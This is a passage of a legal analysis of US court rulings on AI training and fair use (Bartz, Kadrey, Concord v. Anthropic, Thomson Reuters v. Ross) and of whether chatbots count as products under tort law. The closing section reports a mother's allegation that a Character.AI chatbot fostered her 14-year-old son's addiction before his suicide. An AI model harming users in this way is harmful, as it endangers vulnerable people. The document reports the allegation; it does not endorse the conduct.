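In a July 2026 status table, Contreras (2026) listed *Bartz* as settled and *Kadrey* as awaiting trial on its remaining issues, with no early appeal on fair use.

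### Market dilution

Chhabria ruled for Meta but wrote that authors in later cases would "often win" with better evidence. He had in mind a theory that the authors had barely raised, called market dilution. It has three steps:

1. A developer copies books, and the copying makes its model better at writing.
2. People use the model to produce large numbers of new books of the same kinds, which do not copy anyone's expression.
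3. Some readers buy these books instead of the authors' own, so the copying has harmed the market for the authors' books.

Chhabria thought dilution would affect some authors far more than others. Famous writers might lose little, while AI could keep "the next Agatha Christie" from being noticed. He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, because a single person with a model can produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time it takes to write one.

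The wording of the fourth factor helps the authors because it refers to the effect of the use on the market and does not require the harm to come from a copy. Under *Campbell*, courts must also consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. An author can therefore answer Meta's argument that Llama would write just as well without one particular novel.

*Sega* is the best older authority against Chhabria's dilution argument. The Ninth Circuit saw competition from new, independently written games as something copyright should encourage, although Accolade could not have made them without copying Sega's code. Meta can make the same argument about a romance novel written with Llama, if the novel copies nobody's expression. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) that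 copyright law does not recognise dilution as a harm. But Chhabria's argument depends on scale, and *Sega* concerned a handful of games that programmers had written by hand. The Ninth Circuit therefore had no reason to ask whether enough lawful competition could change the answer.

The law professor Sag points out that Chhabria's discussion of dilution is dictum, because Meta won anyway. Neither side had briefed the theory, which also weakens it. But even a holding from Chhabria would not bind other judges, so the theory will spread only if they find it persuasive. The Copyright Office had endorsed it a month before the ruling, in a report on AI training.

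### The OpenAI litigation in New York

Judge Sidney Stein could rule next, and on a much larger scale. He oversees suits in which authors and news publishers accuse OpenAI and its partner Microsoft of infringement. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. The last briefs on summary judgment were due on 6 November 2026, according to *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

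Both sides are asking Stein to settle the points on which Alsup and Chhabria differed. OpenAI (2026) argues that its downloading was part of "a single transformative use" and that the law does not recognise dilution. The Authors Guild (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs want Stein to treat the downloads from Library Genesis as a separate use and rule that it was not fair.

The federal government has taken OpenAI's side on fair use. In a filing of 1 September, the United States (2026) warned that a ruling against fair use would hurt competition, because perhaps only the largest companies could afford the licence fees. The government also rejects the dilution argument unless a model's output is substantially similar to the author's expression or substitutes for it. *US government backs fair use for AI training in OpenAI copyright litigation*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, notes that this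 position departs sharply from the Copyright Office's report and that the filing does not bind Judge Stein.

Two other briefs disagree about how far the older technology rulings reach. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, supports neither party and argues that Alsup and Chhabria "did not announce a new rule". He says they applied a principle that courts have followed for decades in *Sega*, *iParadigms*, *HathiTrust* and *Google Books*: technical copying is fair if it does not communicate the author's original expression to a new audience and does not significantly harm the market in some other way.

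The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, supports the plaintiffs. It argues that courts must decide fair use case by case, so earlier rulings can guide them but do not dictate the result, even when the technologies are similar. It says that *Warhol* has significantly undermined the decisions OpenAI cites, and that those on search engines and reverse engineering are distinguishable anyway. It also points to licences AI companies have already bought, such as OpenAI's 2023 deal with the Associated Press.

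Sag's principle explains the older rulings well, because in each of them users saw either none of the copied expression or a small amount that pointed them to the original. A language model that answers in its own words also doesn't show users the author's expression, so on the first factor the 2025 rulings seem to extend the same principle.

Sag's principle has an exception for market harm, but the older courts never considered competition from machine-written works, the harm that authors now fear most. Neither Google's search engine nor Turnitin could write a rival book or essay. Of the six rulings, only *Sega* involved new competing works, and people wrote those. The older cases therefore leave the fourth factor open for a machine that generates text, and a judge who accepts or rejects market dilution will be making new law. Sag seems to leave some room for the dilution argument. He calls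 it speculative, collective and a poor fit for individual rights, but accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances.

Authors can also argue that a model takes more from a book than an index does. HathiTrust's index recorded which words appeared on which pages. A language model is trained to predict the author's next word, which teaches it how good sentences and stories work. Sag considers such claims about "absorbing" expression vague, and copyright does not protect an author's style or technique. His answer is weaker if the model has memorised the text itself. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that one version of Llama had memorised almost all of a few famous books, including the first Harry Potter novel. Sag would judge a model by what it produces under realistic conditions, which probably excludes the methods researchers use to deliberately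 extract memorised text.

The Copyright Alliance is right that the Supreme Court has refused to write bright-line rules for fair use. But Stein sits in the Second Circuit, so the holdings of *HathiTrust* and *Google Books* bind him. If he wants to rule against OpenAI on facts that those holdings cover, he has to distinguish them on a ground absent from both cases, such as the generation of new text. *Warhol* is less useful to him with the search cases themselves, because finding a book and reading one are clearly different purposes. It is more useful when a model and an author produce the same kind of work for the same customers.

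The comparison is harder still for general-purpose models, because the purpose of the copying is less clear than it was for the older systems. OpenAI copies a novel once, and the resulting model may then debug software, summarise a contract or write another novel. Of these uses, only the last may compete with the novelist. Under *Warhol*, judges must look at each use separately, but the copying for training is finished before any user types a prompt. Alsup and Chhabria both dealt with this by treating training as a single use with a single purpose. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the *Houston Law Review*, accepts that training is transformative but reads *Warhol* to require a separate analysis of the outputs, use by use.

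### Concord v. Anthropic

That approach needs a workable way to divide the outputs, and Judge Lee has had difficulty getting one. The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics to 499 songs. In January 2025 Lee approved an agreement that requires Anthropic to keep safeguards against reproducing lyrics, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*. Two months later she refused to order Anthropic to stop training on the lyrics. She wrote that it was "an open question" whether such training is fair use, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Prohibit Anthropic From Using Lyrics To Train AI*.

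Both sides have since asked her for summary judgment. PayAuthors, a website that follows AI copyright suits, summarizes Anthropic's arguments in *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Anthropic cites *Bartz* and *Kadrey* and says that the lyrics were part of a mass of web text. It also says that a user who prompts Claude for lyrics is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents wrote many of the prompts in evidence. The operators of the older search engines would have found it harder to blame their users, since the operators decided how much of a work every user would see.

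Anthropic claims it had no particular need for the publishers' lyrics. The publishers replied that it therefore cannot justify copying them, as PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) reports. *Warhol* partly supports this reply, because the Court looked for a reason to copy that particular photograph. This reply is weaker if Lee finds that training has a very different purpose from songwriting, since the need for a specific justification is greatest when the two purposes are close.

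At a hearing on 21 October 2026, the publishers said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics over six months, and that these lyrics could crowd the market. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that Lee asked them how Claude's ability to write lyrics supports their claim that demand for their songs is under threat. The question is fair because the number of requests doesn't show how many listeners or licensees chose a synthetic lyric over a real one. Anthropic replied that the publishers had found no specific harm. It had already quoted Universal, which told investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue".

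Lee suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use and wondered how to "slice and dice" the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a second hearing on 30 October, she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and said she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports.

The categories matter because a different older ruling comes closest to each of them:

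| What Claude gives the user | Closest older ruling | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The words of an existing song | *Google Books* | Poorly, because Google limited users to scattered fragments |
| A mash-up of existing lyrics | *Campbell* | Well if the result comments on the songs, less well if it only borrows from them |
| A new lyric that copies no expression | *Sega* | Well on competition from new works, but people wrote Accolade's games |
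| An answer about science, business or code | *HathiTrust* | Well, because the answer does not serve people who want song lyrics |

If Lee rules on each category separately, Anthropic could win on training and still be liable for reproduced lyrics. Such a ruling would also be easier to apply to another model, since a later judge could ask which kinds of output that model produces and how often.

Both motions were still pending when Lee held the second hearing. On 4 November a California federal judge dismissed the publishers' claims over more than 20,000 other songs but allowed them to amend the complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Judge Charles Breyer, in the same California district, will hear fair-use arguments on 18 December in a suit by authors against the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML, according to PayAuthors'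 *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

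## What did the Ross ruling decide, and does it reach generative models?

In all six of the older rulings, the party that copied won. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against the copier in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, holding that ROSS, a startup, had not made fair use of copyrighted annotations when it trained a legal search engine on them. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appeals court decision on whether AI training can be fair use. Authors suing over chatbots want judges to extend the ruling to their cases, while developers want judges to find that it doesn't apply because ROSS's system was narrow.

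### How ROSS trained its search engine

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded ROSS after entering a competition to find uses for IBM's Watson computer. They wanted lawyers to ask a question in plain language and get the relevant passages from judicial opinions. ROSS had about ten million opinions to search, none of them under copyright, but it lacked examples to teach a program which passages answer which questions.

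Westlaw, the research service that Thomson Reuters owns, was full of such examples. Its editors write headnotes, short annotations that each state one point of law from an opinion, and each headnote links to the passage behind it. Westlaw refused to license the headnotes to ROSS because ROSS was a competitor, according to the ABA Journal. ROSS instead bought training material from a company called LegalEase. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the Third Circuit's opinion, describes how the training worked:

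1. LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each of which began with a legal question. The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions.
2. Under each question they put four to six passages from judicial opinions and graded them as great, good, topical or irrelevant. Every memo had to include at least one passage of each grade. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
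3. ROSS converted the memos into a machine-readable format, and its program learned from them to recognise which passages respond well to a question.

Lawyers who used ROSS saw passages from court opinions but never saw headnotes. ROSS charged prices similar to Westlaw's and ran advertisements comparing the two, and some law firms switched to ROSS. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and ROSS has since shut down.

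### Judge Bibas's two rulings

Stephanos Bibas, a Third Circuit judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, ruled on fair use twice. In 2023 he left the question to a jury because, as the law firm Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* explains, he saw disputes of fact, particularly over whether the training was transformative. ROSS said its program had only studied the language patterns in the headnotes so that it could find quotations from opinions. Bibas thought this would be transformative if true.

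Bibas then postponed the trial and invited new motions. In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc.* (Bibas, 2025), he acknowledged that he had been wrong and granted Thomson Reuters summary judgment on fair use. He had concluded that the two sides mostly agreed about what had happened and disagreed about how the law applied, which a judge can decide without a jury.

Bibas found that the first and fourth factors favoured Thomson Reuters. On the first, ROSS had used the headnotes commercially to build a rival research tool. Bibas rejected the comparison with *Sega* and similar rulings because the copying in those cases was necessary to innovate, for example to find out what a program needed to work with a console. *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), by the law firm Skadden, sets out this reasoning. On the fourth, Bibas found harm both to Westlaw's research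 business and to Thomson Reuters' ability to sell its data for training. ROSS had to produce evidence against both kinds of harm, and Bibas thought it had not produced enough.

The second factor favoured ROSS because headnotes are not very creative. The third favoured ROSS because no headnotes appeared in its answers. For that factor, Bibas looked at how much of the copied text became accessible to the public, as quoted in Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*.

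Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, doubts that copying has to be necessary for fair use. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed Google to copy parts of the Java programming platform for its Android phones. Sag points out that other smartphones worked without being easy for Java programmers to write for. His example weakens Bibas's first-factor analysis, but not the finding that ROSS competed for Westlaw's customers.

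Bibas limited his ruling by noting that "only non-generative AI is before me today". He also found infringement for only 2,243 of the 21,787 disputed headnotes and left the rest for trial. The 2,243 came from a batch of 2,830 where ROSS's own expert had said the memo questions closely resembled the headnotes and differed from the opinions. Bibas compared the texts and kept only the headnotes where no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

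ROSS could seek an appeal before that trial because Bibas certified two questions for early review, one on originality and one on fair use. A federal trial judge can certify an important legal question this way, and the appeals court then decides whether to accept it.

### The Third Circuit's reasons

Judge Montgomery-Reeves began by playing down the technology, calling the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", although ROSS had presented it as one about the future of legal AI. She quoted the Third Circuit's 1986 decision in *Whelan v. Jaslow*, which applied copyright to the structure of a program for dental laboratories. The Second Circuit rejected the *Whelan* test as too broad in 1992, which shows that other circuits need not follow the Third Circuit on new technology.

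**Originality.** Copyright protects only works with at least a little creativity. In its appeal brief, ROSS Intelligence (2025) called the headnotes "far from creative". Westlaw's rules partly support this, because they require editors to be accurate and generally to follow the court's language. But editors must also pick out the most important points and give each headnote enough context to make sense alone. The panel held that the headnotes have "a creative spark".

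Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways, because protecting the words would give somebody ownership of the idea. The objection is somewhat persuasive for a headnote that states a simple legal rule in one sentence, but it would rarely help a developer that copied novels or songs.

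The panel held that ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose". ROSS did not sell headnotes and had argued that it harmed no existing or potential market for them. The panel emphasized competition between the two research services, whose market is larger than the one for headnotes alone.

This part of *Ross* departs furthest from the older rulings. Like Accolade and HathiTrust's search service, ROSS showed its users almost nothing of what it had copied. Accolade also competed with Sega, yet it won. The companies' different reasons for copying may reconcile the two results. Accolade had no other way to study functional features that nobody owned. ROSS already had the opinions and could have paid lawyers to write questions from scratch, but the headnotes were "an easy way" to frame them, according to evidence the Third Circuit quotes.

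**Licensing markets.** The court also found a "rapidly developing" market in licences to train AI on headnotes (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). Thomson Reuters was already training its own search products on the headnotes. The court reasoned that a market can exist even if the owner has not yet licensed anyone.

Mills overstates the ruling in concluding that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. When Montgomery-Reeves summarises the holding, she relies on the creative spark, the similar purpose and the direct competition, and does not mention licences. Harm to a licensing market is one part of the fourth fair use factor, which a court still has to weigh against the others.

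The judges also raised ROSS's alleged bad faith in obtaining the headnotes at the June 2026 hearing. ROSS replied that bad faith is irrelevant to fair use and cited *Campbell* and *Sega*, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Bad faith could matter a great deal to developers that downloaded pirated books, but Montgomery-Reeves does not include it in her summary of the holding either.

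### Reconciling Ross with UpCodes

Less than six months before *Ross*, the Third Circuit had ruled for UpCodes, a commercial website that posted complete copies of legally binding technical standards. The American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM), a non-profit, writes the standards and pays for the work by selling them. Legislatures often give a standard legal force by naming it in a statute without reproducing its text, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) explains.

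On 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit refused to make UpCodes take the building codes down while ASTM's suit continued. It thought the effect on ASTM's sales was probably limited and gave weight to the public's access to the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Third Circuit Lets Site Keep Building Codes Online During Suit* (2026). The Third Circuit (2026) then ordered Thomson Reuters and ROSS to explain how the decision affected their case. Both claimed that *UpCodes* supported them, according to LawSites' *Each Side Claims the Same Recent Ruling Supports Its Position* (2026). ROSS Intelligence (2026) argued that the decision encourages innovators to copy available legal standards when they build a new research platform.

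ROSS lost anyway. Since one panel cannot overrule another, both decisions bind trial judges in the circuit, who have to read them consistently. They can do so because the facts differ. UpCodes published rules that people have to obey, and nobody can read those rules without the standard's text. Headnotes are not law, and anyone can read the opinions without them. The cases were also at different stages, since the judges in *UpCodes* only predicted who would probably win, while those in *Ross* reviewed a summary judgment.

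On this reading, *UpCodes* could help a chatbot developer that trained on building codes, which people need to read to obey the law, but it does little for one that trained on novels.

### Which reasons reach a general-purpose model?

Judges Alsup and Chhabria ruled in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* four months after Bibas's second ruling, and both found that training a language model on books was fair use. Bibas's decision did not bind them, and the facts were easy to distinguish. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) lists three differences between *Ross* and the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: ROSS's AI was not generative, headnotes are less creative, and ROSS competed more directly with the owner of the works it copied. The difference in competition also explains much of the disagreement about purpose, because Alsup and Chhabria compared reading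 a book with training a model, which they saw as very different activities, while Bibas compared two services that help lawyers find cases.

However, headnotes are less creative than novels, and the second fair use factor gives more creative works stronger protection. A novelist suing a developer can therefore argue that if copying headnotes was unfair, copying a novel is even less fair.

The Third Circuit's reasons would carry over to general-purpose models to different degrees:

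| Reason in *Ross* | Novelist against a chatbot developer | News publisher against a chatbot developer | Westlaw against a legal assistant built on a general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copied text is original | Carries over easily | Carries over for articles, but not for the facts in them | Carries over directly |
| The two uses have a highly similar purpose | Weak, except when the model writes fiction | Arguable when users ask about current events | Strong |
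| The defendant aims to compete directly | Weak for most uses | Arguable | Strong |
| The copying harms a market for training licences | Carries over if publishers sell such licences | Carries over, since news agencies already sell them | Strong |

Horty's reason model gives a more exact answer. Suppose the Third Circuit's reason consists of the three facts in its summary: the headnotes were creative, ROSS used them for a highly similar purpose, and it aimed to compete directly. If a novelist sues the developer of a general-purpose model in Delaware, the novel is creative, but the developer denies the similar purpose and the direct competition. If the judge agrees with the developer, part of the reason is missing and either side may win. Suppose instead that a developer trains a general model on Westlaw's headnotes and sells it to law firms as a research assistant. All three facts are present,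 so Thomson Reuters must win unless the developer has a new factor in its favour. The developer would probably say that its model writes new text. But Thomson Reuters could argue that this fact supports its own side, because a written answer may replace Westlaw more completely than a list of quotations does. As in the résumé example, Horty's model cannot settle who is right.

The licensing argument extends most easily to generative models, because it does not depend on what the finished system does. A developer that trains on a work without paying has avoided the same fee whether the result is a search engine or a chatbot. The Third Circuit and the two California judges also disagree most clearly on this argument. Alsup held that authors have no right to a market in training licences, and Chhabria called the argument circular. The Third Circuit took such a market into account while it was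 still developing.

The licensing passage is hard to dismiss as dictum if the court relied on both it and direct competition to decide the fourth factor. The Supreme Court held in *Woods v. Interstate Realty* (1949) that when a decision rests on two grounds, neither is dictum, so it would not matter if direct competition would have been enough by itself. A developer has a better argument that Thomson Reuters differs from most novelists, because it sells research services and was already using its headnotes to train them. Most novelists do not train AI, so they would need other evidence that a market for their books as training data exists or is likely to develop.

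In New York, Judge Stein can treat *Ross* only as persuasive, and his own circuit has precedents both for and against counting lost licensing fees. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit counted lost fees from markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Texaco had photocopied journal articles for its researchers when it could have bought licences. The same court refused to count lost fees for search in *HathiTrust*. If Stein thinks training is more like search than photocopying, *HathiTrust* is the closer precedent, and the Third Circuit's view of licensing will matter less to him.

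*Ross* may also help authors who argue market dilution. ROSS's answers contained none of the copied expression, yet the court still counted the company's competition against fair use. An author can argue that competition from a machine-written novel should count in the same way, even if the novel copies nobody's sentences. The analogy is incomplete because ROSS was one company trying to take customers from one rival, whereas dilution comes from many users writing many books. But *Ross* makes it harder for a developer to argue that competition counts only if the competing product contains copied text.

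### Is "generative" the right dividing line?

Montgomery-Reeves wrote that ROSS's AI was not generative, since "it would only return text passages from preexisting judicial opinions". Developers can therefore correctly say that the Third Circuit has not ruled on generative AI, but the court left open whether its answer would be different. A Third Circuit judge in a chatbot case may still find the reasoning in *Ross* convincing.

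In 2025, Sag called Bibas's use of the distinction "murky" and objected that Bibas offered little guidance on what separates ROSS from generative AI, or from the plagiarism checkers and digital libraries that had won earlier cases. Turnitin, HathiTrust and Google's search services did not generate text either, and all of them won, so the fact that ROSS's system wrote nothing cannot fully explain why ROSS lost. Its competition with Westlaw explains the result much better.

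The distinction could also help either side. A developer can argue under the first fair-use factor, the purpose and character of the use, that a model which writes new text adds something new, as *Campbell* requires, and so has a better defence than ROSS had. An author can argue that the defence is weaker than ROSS's under the fourth factor, the effect on the market, because a model that writes can replace authors.

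Some of ROSS's supporters told the Third Circuit in September 2025 that the line is also technically unsound, because AI does not divide neatly into two types, and that the classification should not decide whether a use is transformative. Much of this is right. A search engine like ROSS's and a chatbot both learn by adjusting parameters to fit examples. A developer can use a language model to rank passages, or limit a chatbot to exact quotations. Many AI research assistants do both jobs, first retrieving passages and then writing an answer from them. CoCounsel, which Thomson Reuters sells, works roughly this way.

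A company could train a language model on headnotes, release it as a search engine that only returns quotations, and a year later change a setting so that it writes memos. The copying would have taken place before the first release. If the distinction between generative and non-generative AI decided the case, the legality of that copying would depend on a setting the company can change at will.

However, the distinction does describe a difference in what users receive, which affects whether they still need the original. Judges can account for this by asking what each product gives its users and which customers it takes from the copyright owner, without first classifying the underlying model. For a general-purpose model, this would probably mean judging each kind of use separately, as Judge Lee has tried to do with Claude and song lyrics.

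### How lawyers read the ruling, and whether it will last

In *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, the law firm Stevens & Lee predicted that a win for Thomson Reuters would lend significant weight to copyright owners' arguments in the suits against OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. It also expected more licensing deals. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance takes the same view of the decision itself in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). The arguments about licensing, and about competition from products whose output doesn't copy the original, give developers some reason to worry. Madigan's reading is less persuasive for uses that have little to do with the copied work, such as debugging software with a model trained on novels.

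Authors Alliance, which supports authors who want their work to reach a wide public, thinks the decision harms fair use. It had warned during the appeal, as quoted in Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing*, that Bibas's reasoning could discourage artists who sketch famous paintings, students who translate passages for practice, and researchers who copy texts to extract facts. This seems too pessimistic if direct competition is central to the holding, because a student who translates a page is not taking the publisher's customers. The warning is more serious if later courts rely mainly on licensing, because a publisher can offer a licence for almost any use, including research.

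Thomson Reuters asked for a narrow decision. "This is not a generative AI case," it wrote in its brief, according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. The company may not have wanted a rule against all AI training, since it also sells generative tools.

The decision may not be final. On 7 October ROSS asked for three more weeks, until 3 November, to seek rehearing by the full Third Circuit, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). It has since urged the full court to reconsider, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. No ruling on that request had been reported by early December 2026. If the court refuses, ROSS will normally have 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to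 hear the case. If the court agrees, it will usually vacate the panel's opinion, which would leave the country without an appellate precedent on AI training until the full court rules. In the meantime, *Ross* binds federal trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but not those in New York and California, where the largest suits over chatbots are.

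## Is a chatbot a product, as driver-assistance software and apps have been?

Families who believe that a chatbot harmed or killed a relative sue under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Copyright rulings on the same models give them little help. Their lawyers rely on older cases about flight charts, phone apps, social media feeds and Tesla's Autopilot, and the companies answer with cases about books and video games. Much of the dispute is over whether a chatbot is a product, because a company that sells a defective product can be liable even if the company was careful.

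### Negligence, strict liability and design defects

A plaintiff who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, even if the company took reasonable care.

California's Supreme Court established strict liability for products in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, then put the rule in section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts, which many states follow. The machine that injured Greenman was a home workshop tool that could work as a saw, a drill or a lathe, so strict liability has covered tools with several uses from the start. But the manufacturer had planned and advertised each use.

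The Institute's later Restatement (Third) defines a product as commercially distributed tangible personal property. It also counts other items, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way. A negligence claim does not require a product, so a plaintiff can still have a case if the court decides that a chatbot is not one.

Most chatbot plaintiffs allege a design defect, a flaw in a product's plan rather than in one faulty unit. Courts use two tests for it:

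- **Consumer expectations.** A design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect when using the product in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
- **Risk against utility.** A design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the Restatement (Third), the plaintiff must also identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk.

The second test resembles Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula for negligence, under which a defendant should take a precaution if B < P × L. B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

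States differ on which test applies. Florida's Supreme Court uses consumer expectations, and in 2015 it refused to require proof of an alternative design. California accepts either test under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Once a California plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That rule could greatly help chatbot plaintiffs, many of whom have sued in California.

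### Books, flight charts and a risk score

The precedent AI companies most need is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas and expression in a book are not a product, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. The judges feared that liability would discourage people from sharing ideas.

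In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit had to distinguish its own ruling in *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), which concerned a plane crash near Las Vegas. The pilots' chart had two drawings of the approach that seemed to be on the same scale, although one covered three miles and the other fifteen. The court in *Aetna* treated the chart as a defective product. The *Winter* court compared such charts to a compass, and the mushroom book at issue to a book about how to use one. It added, in dictum, that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

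In a later case about charts, *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the Ninth Circuit upheld the chart maker's liability even though the chart accurately reproduced a landing procedure that the federal government had got wrong. So wrong information can be the defect, even without a badly drawn diagram, if it reaches people inside a tool.

*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) is the closest of the older rulings to AI. New Jersey courts use a scoring formula called the Public Safety Assessment to estimate whether a defendant will commit a crime or miss a hearing if released before trial. A mother sued the foundation that developed it, alleging that a man released after such an assessment murdered her son a few days later. The Third Circuit held that the assessment was not a product under New Jersey law because the foundation did not distribute it commercially and because it consisted of information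 and recommendations, which are unlike tangible property.

The point about information helps OpenAI and Google, but the point about commercial distribution does not, because they run chatbots as a business. However, the Third Circuit designated its opinion as non-precedential, so it does not bind later courts. *Winter* was a federal court's reading of California law, and California's own courts may reject that reading.

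An app that only identifies mushrooms resembles a flight chart, because users rely on it as a tool for one technical job. A chatbot does the same job when somebody sends it a photograph of a mushroom and asks whether the mushroom is safe to eat, but it can also write an essay on mushrooms in folklore. *Jeppesen* is the better comparison for the identification, and *Winter* for the essay. A judge who follows both precedents may have to treat the same model as a product for some of its answers but not others.

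*Winter* also depends on a concern that liability would discourage authors. This concern applies less well to a chatbot, because no person wrote its reply. It still has some force, since a developer that fears liability may make its model refuse to answer useful questions about mushrooms.

### Apps and social media feeds

Snapchat once had a filter that let users show their speed on a photo or video. In 2017, three young men died when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them had opened the filter. The parents of the two passengers sued the company, Snap, for negligent design, alleging that many users believed the app would reward them for reaching a high enough speed. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let the suit continue despite Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for users' posts, because the claim concerned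 Snap's own design rather than anything a user had posted. Since the appeal was about Section 230, the court did not decide whether Snapchat is a product for strict liability.

Two judges in California did address that question in 2023, in suits over children's addiction to social media, and disagreed. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the state suits, ruled that strict product liability does not cover the platforms but allowed negligence claims. A month later Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal suits, considered each feature separately. She asked whether an alleged defect, such as weak parental controls, was more like a flaw in a physical object or an idea, and let many of the product claims continue.

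Kuhl's approach has not stopped plaintiffs from winning. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed a young user. The verdict suggests that chatbot plaintiffs could win on negligence even in a court that refuses to call software a product, though a jury verdict sets no precedent.

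### Benavides v. Tesla

The largest verdict over a narrow AI system came in a federal court in Miami in August 2025. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through the end of a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

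Tesla blamed McGee, who was speeding and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the software's control of the car's speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to check that they were watching, and encouraged them to trust it too much. The jury found that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn of its dangers.

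| | McGee | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the fault | 67% | 33% |
| Share of the $129 million in compensation | about $86 million | about $43 million |
| Punitive damages | none | $200 million |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, so Tesla was the only defendant at trial, and the verdict against it was $243 million. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

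*Benavides* is more useful for deciding how to divide fault than for deciding whether a chatbot is a product, because Autopilot comes inside a car, which is undoubtedly a product. Tesla had told drivers to keep their eyes on the road and McGee ignored that, but the jury still put a third of the fault on the company. OpenAI likewise sets rules for using ChatGPT and argues that a user who broke them caused the harm.

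The alternative design was easier to describe for Autopilot than it will be for a chatbot. Tesla's manual said the steering feature was meant for controlled-access highways, so the plaintiffs could propose that the car use its location to switch the feature off elsewhere. A chatbot's developer has no comparable list of the conversations it built the model for.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

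In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida became the first to apply the product cases to a large language model. Character Technologies runs Character A.I., an app on which users chat with AI characters, including imitations of fictional people and celebrities. Sewell Setzer III began using it at 14. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months and withdrew from his family. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after last chatting with one of the characters.

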